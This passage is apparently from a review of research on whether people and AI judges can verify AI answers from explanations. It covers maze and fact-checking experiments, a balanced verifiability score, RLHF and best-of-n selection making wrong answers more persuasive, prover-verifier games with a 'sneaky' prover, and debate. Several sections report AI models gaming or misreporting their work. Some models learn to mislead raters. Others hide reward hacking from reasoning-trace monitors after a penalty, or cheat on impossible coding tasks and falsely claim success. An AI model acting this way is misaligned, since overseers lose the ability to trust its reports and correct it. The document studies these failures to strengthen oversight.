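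Complementary performance depends on how well people solve problems themselves, as well as on how well they verify the AI's answers. Suppose an AI system is right 10% of the time and its explanations let two people always tell whether its answer is right. When they reject an answer, they solve the problem themselves, which one can do 80% of the time and the other 50%. The first will score 82% overall and the second 55%. An overseer who only has to accept or reject answers doesn't need to solve the problems they reject.

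### When people bother to check

Before this theory, many studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) pointed out that in these studies the AI system alone did better than people using it. In one study on identifying fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 51% for people alone, 87% for the system alone, and 75% for people with the system's help. The explanations might have raised people's scores just by making them defer to the system more often.

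Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the system scored 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%.

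Explanations, even those written by a person, did not improve on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer lowered people's accuracy when the system was wrong.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people will check an AI's answer when checking takes clearly less effort than doing the task themselves and there is enough to gain. They proposed that reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so the explanation doesn't make checking easier.

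Five experiments with 731 people tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighted routes made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but in mazes of 50 × 50, people who saw the routes accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were harder to follow, and people who received them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

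A rough calculation shows why the payment matters. Suppose a check always exposes a wrong suggestion and leads to the right exit. With a system that is right 80% of the time, checking changes the result in one maze out of five and is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. If the system were right 98% of the time, a check would be worth only one cent even at the higher rate. An overseer therefore has less reason to check a better model, even if each mistake is just as harmful.

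The mazes show when people bother to check, but every wrong suggestion in them had a visible flaw. A language model can explain a wrong answer without leaving anything so easy to find. In one version of the mazes, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong suggestion. To colour its routes this way, a system would already have to detect that they were invalid.

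### Cheaper checks in later studies

More recent experiments compare explanations with other ways of making answers easier to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. The acceptance rates and d′ in the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

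| Shown with the answer | Seconds per correct verdict | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 86% | 2.0 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% | 83% | 1.9 |
| Explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% | 81% | 1.8 |

People with explanations were fastest but accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. Most of the difference was in how readily they accepted answers. The decision criterion was about −1.2 with explanations, −0.4 with the full article and −0.1 with the paragraphs, while d′ was similar in all three groups. The explanations contained some information about errors, because the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong, contrary to its instructions.

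With the paragraphs, readers spent less time looking for evidence and still reached their own verdict. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review, uses Kim and colleagues' experiment with source links to draw a similar distinction between features that make an answer easier to check and features that make it seem more authoritative.

Presentation can also make reasoning easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 people solutions to primary-school mathematics problems. Some read ordinary text, while others saw the same reasoning in an interactive display that coloured each quantity and showed the steps one at a time, as lines of code or as a diagram. People detected errors 73.5% of the time with ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% of the time with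 the interactive versions, which were also slightly faster to use. But 450 of the 500 solutions contained planted errors, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often people would wrongly reject a correct one.

More structure does not always make errors easier to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 people looked for planted errors in GPT-5's reasoning, presented in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5% of the errors and mistakenly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the reasoning began with an explicit plan, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, yet slightly more people named this format as their favourite. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

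### A score for verifiability

Zhu and colleagues wanted a score that an overseer could not raise just by agreeing with a model that is usually right. Their measure, v_bal ("balanced verifiability"), sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the overseer accepted it without a justification. The score is the average, across the four groups, of the share of verdicts the overseer gets right with the justification.

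Here is an invented example with 200 answers, of which 160 are right.

| Answer | Verdict without justification | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with justification | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 140 | 133 | 0.95 |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 30 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

v_bal = (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.66

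With the justifications, the overseer's ordinary accuracy rises from 85% to 86%, but she accepts 17 of the 40 wrong answers instead of 10. The low scores in the last two rows reflect the additional wrong answers she accepts.

An overseer who accepts every answer scores 0.5, and so does one who repeats her earlier verdicts. But a score above 0.5 does not prove that the justifications helped. An overseer who ignores them and judges every answer afresh will have a v_bal of 0.80 if she is right 80% of the time in each cell. The measure is therefore most informative when it compares different justifications for the same answers.

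### The same justifications, different overseers

How useful a justification appears can depend on who reads it. Zhu and colleagues compared overseers on competition-level mathematics. Justifications gave the 19 undergraduates no clear benefit, but they raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points among AI judges that had to answer immediately.

The difference comes mainly from what each overseer could do alone. The students had up to four minutes per problem and had all passed a test on spotting errors in similar solutions. They could work out most of the answers themselves, so they learned little from the justifications. The AI judges had to answer without reasoning first, so the justifications gave them working they would otherwise have lacked. When the judges could reason before answering, justifications added only about six points.

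A justification is most useful to an overseer who can't solve the problem but can follow a solution. In Palod and colleagues' study, readers of exam problems who already knew a solution gained nothing from explanations. Psychologists have also found that when groups solve problems together, a member with the right answer can persuade the others only if they know enough to recognise a correct solution. Fok and Weld connect this condition to verification.

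Zhu and colleagues used only AI judges in their other experiments. The judges reasoned before giving a verdict when they saw only the answer, but had to give a verdict immediately when they saw the justification. With these settings, the judges' verdicts agreed moderately with the students'. The settings may also make the judges rely more on a justification than they would if they could reason first.

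### Training and errors that are harder to catch

Zhu and colleagues then asked whether training that makes a model more accurate also makes its errors easier to catch. They tested two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, at four stages. The first is the base model, which has learned only to continue text. The second comes after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good replies, and the third after preference optimisation, which trains it to favour replies that raters prefer. The fourth is the released model.

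The table shows results for Tulu on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The last four columns are the cells of v_bal. "Before" means without the justification.

| Stage | Answers right | v_bal | Wrong, accepted before | Wrong, rejected before | Right, rejected before | Right, accepted before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
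| Preference optimisation | 82% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Released model | 88% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that v_bal changed little while accuracy rose sharply, but their detailed figures are somewhat more favourable to training. Across the two models and four sets of questions, v_bal was 0.05 to 0.13 higher for the released model than for the base model in all eight comparisons. Most of the gain came from right answers, which judges had often rejected when the base model explained them. However, in all eight comparisons, judges became worse at sticking to a correct rejection after reading the justification.

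Preference optimisation had the clearest effect on wrong answers. On GSM8K, judges who read Tulu's justifications from before this stage of training caught 71.7% of the wrong answers they had previously accepted, compared with 60.2% for justifications from after it. Across both models and all four sets of questions, scores fell in 14 of 16 comparisons for wrong answers and rose in 14 of 16 for right ones, because the justifications had made judges more willing to accept both. Because v_bal averages the two scores, it fell only on GSM8K and rose on the other three sets.

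Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation makes all replies more fluent and so removes cues that would reveal errors. The consistent direction of the drops supports this better than the size of any one drop. In the cell where the score fell from 0.717 to 0.602, the released Tulu model scores 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424 in different parts of the study. Only about 24 of its 200 answers on GSM8K were wrong, so the score for a single cell is very noisy.

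### Do stronger models make subtler mistakes?

More accurate models generally had lower v_bal scores. The table shows results for GSM8K and the MMLU exam questions. "Rejections kept" is the share of wrong answers that judges had rejected without a justification and still rejected with one.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | v_bal | Rejections kept | MMLU accuracy | v_bal | Rejections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
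| OLMo2-7B | 75% | 0.76 | 72% | 56% | 0.65 | 84% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 78% | 0.80 | 76% | 62% | 0.63 | 66% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88% | 0.79 | 77% | 63% | 0.65 | 84% |
| Grok-4 | 93% | 0.63 | 50% | 72% | 0.54 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 0.57 | 26% | 83% | 0.56 | 28% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97% | 0.64 | 43% | 77% | 0.59 | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 0.65 | 36% | 71% | 0.64 | 57% |

Stronger models may have a lower v_bal because they write more persuasive justifications. But their v_bal could also fall even if their justifications were no more persuasive than a weak model's, because strong models get the easy questions right and their remaining mistakes may be on questions where anyone would struggle to see the error.

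The four cells allow a partial test of whether judges accepted wrong answers only because the errors were hard to see. Judges often rejected a strong model's wrong answer and then accepted it after reading the justification. On MMLU, they kept only 20% of their correct rejections of Grok-4's answers, compared with at least 66% for the three weakest models. Hard-to-see errors alone don't easily explain this, because judges who missed the errors would have accepted the answers from the start.

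However, it doesn't rule out the other interpretation. A judge that can't solve a question may reject a wrong answer by luck and then be persuaded by almost any argument, and this would happen more often on hard questions. The judges also lost their chance to reason when they received the justification. A better test would have weak and strong models justify the same wrong answers.

The GSM8K figures for strong models are particularly unreliable. Qwen3-8B got about four of the 200 questions wrong, and those four answers determine half of its v_bal. If the answer key contains a mistake or two, a judge's score could drop for accepting an answer that was right. MMLU is more reliable, since Grok-4 got about 57 questions wrong and DeepSeek-V3 about 33.

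The results also don't isolate the effect of size. Zhu and colleagues group Qwen3 with the frontier models, but the version they tested has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the small models. Higher accuracy doesn't always come with lower verifiability either. On MATH500, a set of competition-level problems, Llama4-Maverick was right 90% of the time and had the highest v_bal of the seven models, 0.83. Judges kept 81% of their correct rejections and caught 78% of the wrong answers they had previously accepted.

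### Second solutions and outside facts

In the study's cleanest comparisons, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the justifications but left the answers unchanged. They used the three small models and had Tulu do the rewriting. Three of the rewrites changed only the style. In a fourth, Tulu compared the solution with several alternatives from the same model and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, they also tried a fact-check, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each claim and the rewrite flagged the doubtful ones with visible notes.

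The table gives the range of changes in v_bal across the three models. TruthfulQA consists of questions on which models tend to be confidently wrong.

| Rewrite | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | −0.003 to +0.028 | −0.040 to −0.015 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Numbered steps | −0.010 to +0.030 | −0.047 to −0.017 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
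| Shorter and simpler | −0.017 to +0.020 | −0.080 to −0.058 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other solutions | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.027 to +0.083 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Outside fact-check | – | – | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Comparing solutions helped every model on both sets of mathematics problems, mostly by exposing wrong answers. If two solutions to a problem reach different totals, at least one is wrong, and the first step where they differ shows where to look. Working through that step can settle which is right.

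Factual claims give readers much less to check. If one answer dates a treaty to 1648 and another to 1658, a reader without a source can't tell which is correct. A model may also repeat the same false claim in every attempt, and the agreement then makes the mistake look more credible. This may have happened with Tulu on TruthfulQA. Of the wrong answers that judges had accepted without a justification, they caught 42% with the original justifications but only about 20% after the comparison.

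The fact-check was the only rewrite that helped every model on both sets of factual questions, but it added a second opinion from a much stronger model. Anyone with a reliable fact-checker could ask it directly whether the answer is correct. Even with the fact-checker's notes, judges on MMLU accepted 41–49% of the wrong answers they had accepted before seeing a justification.

The failure of restyling is less surprising for AI judges than it would be for people. A clearer layout saves a person effort, which she may use to check more. An AI judge that has to answer at once can't do this extra checking. Zhu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict the gains that Zhou and colleagues found when people used interactive displays.

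Zhu and colleagues also rewrote justifications to sound uncertain when the model had low confidence in its answer. They varied the share of answers they hedged, starting with the least confident. Hedging all of the answers or none of them usually worked best, and the gain in v_bal was typically below 0.02. Evidently, the models' confidence didn't indicate well enough which answers were wrong. Matching wording to confidence did help readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, but there the models' confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well.

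Zhu and colleagues tried nine ways of picking one reply out of five, such as taking the shortest or the one with the most steps, but none consistently raised v_bal. Picking the reply that Llama3.1-8B rated most likely to be true raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 by four percentage points but lowered v_bal by 0.05.

### Which errors a reader can find

Together, these experiments suggest that an explanation is most useful when the evidence for the answer is in the text. A reader can check a multiplication using only the question and the written steps, but can't tell from a statement that a drug is safe in pregnancy whether it is true. A quotation can bring the evidence into the text, but only if the reader can trust that it is genuine and in context. An explanation of a scan or photograph can point to the evidence, but the evidence remains in the image.

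The error also has to show up in a small part of the explanation. Irons and colleagues found that which supporting material people had did not affect their accuracy on simple answers, such as the location of a study. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with an explanation. A summary can be wrong because of what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true, so a reader has to know what is missing to check it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was an accurate judge overall, similarly missed many errors in which a qualification had been left out.

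Even in a calculation, an error may become visible only after the step that caused it. Suppose a problem says that five more than half of a bus's 40 seats are taken, and a model reads this as five fewer, so it starts with 15 passengers instead of 25. When 18 get off, it gets −3. A reader will notice the negative number, but the subtraction is correct and the mistake is in the first line. If only ten had got off, the model would have reported five passengers and nothing would have looked wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the same problem in automated checkers, which can attribute an error to a later step than the one that introduced it.

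Finally, checking an explanation has to take the particular reader much less effort than solving the problem. Almost anyone can check a route through a large maze far more easily than they could find one, but checking a page of argument about a short logic question may be little easier than answering the question. A long proof can be easy enough for a mathematician to check but not for a reader who would first have to learn the subject. That reader can check the proof no more easily than the bare answer, and may be able to judge only how well the proof is written.

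## What happens when models are trained on graded explanations

A grader who can judge only how well a proof is written will give high marks to some wrong proofs. If a developer then trains a model on those marks, the model will write more proofs like the ones that scored well, including those that were convincing but wrong. A good explanation can then stop being evidence of a right answer, even if the grader is as careful as before.

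### Selecting the most convincing mistake

Suppose a grader gives her top mark to 20% of explanations of right answers and 2% of explanations of wrong ones. A top mark then has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it is strong evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a developer then has the model attempt each question n times and keeps the attempt with the highest mark. The chance that the kept attempt has a top mark is 1 − 0.8ⁿ if the model always gets the question right, and 1 − 0.98ⁿ if it never does.

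| Attempts per question | Winner has top mark, question always solved | Winner has top mark, question never solved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 1.2 |

When a model makes 100 attempts at a question, a top mark on one of them is almost no evidence that it can solve the question. The grader is as strict as before and still gives the top mark to only one wrong answer in 50. But if the model can't solve the question, all 100 attempts are wrong, and at least one of them will usually get the top mark.

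The same procedure works well on questions the model sometimes gets right. If 50 of the 100 attempts are right, about ten right answers and one wrong one will get top marks, so the winner is right roughly 90% of the time. Even if only five attempts are right, the winner is right about a third of the time. Selection therefore makes the model more accurate overall, but it also makes the remaining mistakes more convincing.

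Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. The model attempts many questions and gets a score for each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal framework for measuring which pressures in this training make a trait more common.

This can happen without the model deceiving anyone. Deception would require the model to register that its answer was wrong and write the explanation to hide this. In the example, the model might attempt a correct solution every time. Selection requires only that some mistakes look more convincing than others and that the grader can't detect the most convincing ones. A search for bad intentions in the model could therefore find nothing, even though its explanations had become misleading.

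### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to get higher scores from a reward model that imitates human raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

The researchers used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. A Llama 2 model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and a DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on the website ChatbotArena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each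 problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
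|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

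Training barely changed how many outputs were correct. If that number stayed the same, the changes in approval and in mistaken verdicts imply that, as a share of all outputs, approved wrong ones rose by 11, 8 and 14 percentage points in the three rows, while approved correct ones changed by −5, +1 and 0 points. People therefore became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. This is more serious than the shift Cai and colleagues found in AI judges, which became more lenient with both correct and wrong answers when they saw explanations.

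Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some defended one option at the start and the other at the end, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the answer. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more persuasive. One argument included made-up figures on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a rater cited those figures as a reason to agree.

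Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues checked for other causes. The raters hadn't become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after RLHF and wrote more varied tests for them. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people much less often when they were wrong. The harm therefore seems to have come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

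The reward for passing two easy tests may have been bound to produce bad programs, but it was a reasonable substitute for a rater with ten minutes. Raters' verdicts correlated almost as well with this reward (0.59) as with one another (0.63), and less well with true correctness (0.49). The reward was not a reasonable substitute for a developer who runs a full set of tests.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe of the model's internal activity. This method had detected flawed programs almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.3%) in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. The result is expected if selection produced the errors without any intent to mislead, but the probe may instead have failed to transfer to a different model.

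Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what RLHF does today. Zhu and colleagues' later results on preference optimisation point in the same direction, although the AI judges in their study also became more likely to accept correct answers.

### Keeping solutions checkable

Rewarding only right answers removes the incentive to persuade, but it can produce explanations that people struggle to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems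 the model couldn't reliably solve.

Kirchner and colleagues instead used a game between two models. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles, which a prompt assigns at random. The helpful role rewards it most for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the misleading role, which the researchers call "sneaky", rewards it most for wrong solutions that do. The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones by training on problems with known answers.

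Each round starts with the original models. The researchers first train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, which from the second round on includes the misleading prover's earlier work. They then train the prover against this verifier. The game aims at two conditions:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write.

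Soundness requires much more than a low average false-acceptance rate. The grader in the earlier example accepted only 2% of wrong answers, but a developer could still find one of those answers by making enough attempts. The misleading prover searches for such answers during training, which gives the verifier a chance to learn from them. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a stable outcome of the game satisfies both conditions if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, so in their experiments they aimed only to satisfy the conditions approximately.

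Over successive rounds, the misleading prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more likely to be right. The researchers were surprised that people benefited, because the prover was trained only to convince a small model.

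The game worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training in the game became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool in later rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

Contractors caught fewer of the misleading prover's errors in later rounds of the game, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed. The helpful and misleading provers are the same model with different prompts, so a developer who trains a helpful prover this way also gets a model that can write subtle errors on request.

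### Separating solving from explaining

The prover was also less accurate after training with the game than after training for right answers alone, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% without it. Kim and Lee suggest that the game requires one model both to find the right answer and to make it easy to check.

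Kim and Lee split these jobs between two models. They trained a solver only to get answers right and then left it unchanged. They trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the same answer. A misleading version of the translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 primary-school problems.

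| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less convincing because the prover in that game had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low score. They also used an old Llama 2 model and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, reporting only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

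The translator's text is a post-hoc justification, so it may help a reader check the answer without describing how the solver worked. (Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a different use of the word.)

The translator may write a good defence of a wrong answer, and the reward partly discourages this. When the solver is wrong, the reward penalises translations that the verifier finds more convincing than average, but it penalises the less convincing ones even more. The translator therefore still does better by defending a wrong answer moderately well than by defending it badly.

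### When a penalty reaches the reasoning trace

Another advantage of separate explanations is that graders don't have to grade the solver's reasoning trace. Traces can be very informative before anyone grades them. Models sometimes "reward hack", which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and they often discuss it openly in their traces. OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that an AI monitor caught reward hacking much better when it could read the trace than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

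Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solutions showed 26% more of the features associated with shortcuts, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

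If those features are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who monitored the vocabulary of the traces would have seen a large improvement even though the model's behaviour got worse.

A trace that mentioned no shortcut also became weaker evidence that the model had taken none. Suppose a model mentions a shortcut only when it takes one. At the start, finding no mention in a trace would have cut the odds of a shortcut to about a ninth of what they were before reading it. By the end, it would have cut them only to a little over a third.

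This was one small run that did not produce a released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Even if only the final output is graded, training may make the reasoning trace less informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments in toy environments, found that penalising a model when its final output mentioned a form of cheating also removed the mention from its reasoning. Training could hide signs of wrong answers in the same way. If graders mark down explanations in which the model says it guessed, the model may keep guessing but stop mentioning it, even in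 its trace.

### Tasks with no answer key

Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could show that graders were approving wrong outputs. Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers to train the verifier and to reward the two provers. Many important tasks have no answer key, so nobody can measure how often graders accept wrong answers or decide which solutions should count as successes for the misleading prover.

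*Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines such tasks in AI safety research, for example judging what a test of a model's honesty implies about its behaviour in use. It calls tasks "fuzzy" if they lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks, including much ordinary writing, are easy to supervise because people reliably recognise a good result even if they can't define one. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed, so human approval doesn't guarantee that the work is right.

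The main reason is again selection. Training on approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose 100 of a model's research reports each contain one error. Sixty have a slip in the working, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 40 rest on a bad assumption, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 58 of the errors and miss 42. If training removes nine-tenths of the slips and none of the bad assumptions, 46 errors remain. Reviewers catch about nine of those and miss about 37.

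The model's work has improved, and slightly fewer errors get past the reviewers. But the reviewers now catch only 20% of the errors instead of 58%, so their approval is much weaker evidence that a report is sound. If training replaces more than six of the 54 slips that no longer occur with bad assumptions, more errors will get through than before.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives further reasons to expect undetected errors. Models may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't know to look for, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Several approved reports may also share a flaw. If ten papers conclude that a model is safe but depend on the same doubtful assumption, they provide far less reassurance than ten independent results.

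Some kinds of dishonest reporting are already common when a model can't complete a task. The paper cites developers' own tests from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such cases fairly easily, but the worry is about research questions where they can't tell that the model couldn't do the task.

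Scientists have often made shared errors of judgement and corrected them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. The paper argues that safety researchers may not get the same chance, because a mistaken safety assessment could be exposed only when a dangerous model is released.

It considers two other ways to train models for such tasks. Developers could train them on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but checking whether it did would require the judgement that people lack. They could also break a hard task into parts that are easier for people to judge. Some parts would still require judgement, and the verdicts are difficult to combine when they share assumptions. Both approaches are still open research problems.

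There are still good reasons to train models on explanations where people can check them. Process supervision, which grades each step, has helped to pick out correct answers in mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues found that explanations can deteriorate when training rewards only the final answer. When a model sometimes gets a question right, even an imperfect grader can make correct answers more common.

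A developer can test whether such training has made mistakes more convincing by setting aside questions with known answers. Overseers judge the model's explanations of its answers to these questions before and after training. The questions include some that the model gets wrong both times, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If overseers accept more of the wrong answers after training, a rise in approval on other tasks is poor evidence that the model has improved. For tasks without an answer key, the test provides only indirect evidence, because the model may make kinds of errors there that it doesn't make on checkable questions.

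## Two-sided explanations, critiques and debate

Training on approval can teach a model to defend wrong answers well. One proposed remedy is to show the overseer arguments both for and against an answer. In Palod and colleagues' study, a single model wrote both sides. In other experiments, a separate model argues against the answer.

### The argument for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on a game in which two of them take turns making short statements about a question. A person then judges which one gave the most true and useful information. The reason to expect a judge to learn more from this than from one explanation comes down to three claims:

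1. A capable advocate can find support for almost any answer, so the support says little about whether the answer is right.
2. An equally capable opponent can find the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer.
3. A judge can recognise a flaw once someone points it out, even if she could not have found it.

If all three hold, a supporting argument has a likelihood ratio near 1, while a sound objection appears only when something is wrong. A reader skimming a page of arithmetic may miss the line "25 × 6 = 140", but if a critic points it out, the reader only has to check one multiplication.

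Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. In many of these experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. The same judge would score 90% with an adviser that chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time. Debate could therefore beat this kind of consultancy without beating the explanation of an ordinary model, which chooses its own answer.

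### Early experiments

The first studies used human debaters and questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried one round of argument and then two, with judges who had limited access to the story. The judges depended on short quotations from the text, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

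Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had better results with skilled human debaters. Judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they heard a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which supports the claim about lone advocates. But in one debate the person defending the right answer lied about the story, the opponent exposed the lie, and the judge chose the wrong answer. A lie is stronger evidence that the debater is unreliable than that the debater's answer is wrong.

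Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and found that debate helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the debaters were optimised to persuade. The choice of judge affects such comparisons. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, describes an experiment in which the AI judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. Debate still did better in follow-up work with a better-calibrated judge.

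In all these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not freely read. Debate may therefore have helped by revealing evidence, without making the judge better at checking an argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where judges could see the whole problem, and compared it with AI judges answering alone. Debate generally beat a single adviser, but when nothing was hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

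### People judging debates between stronger models

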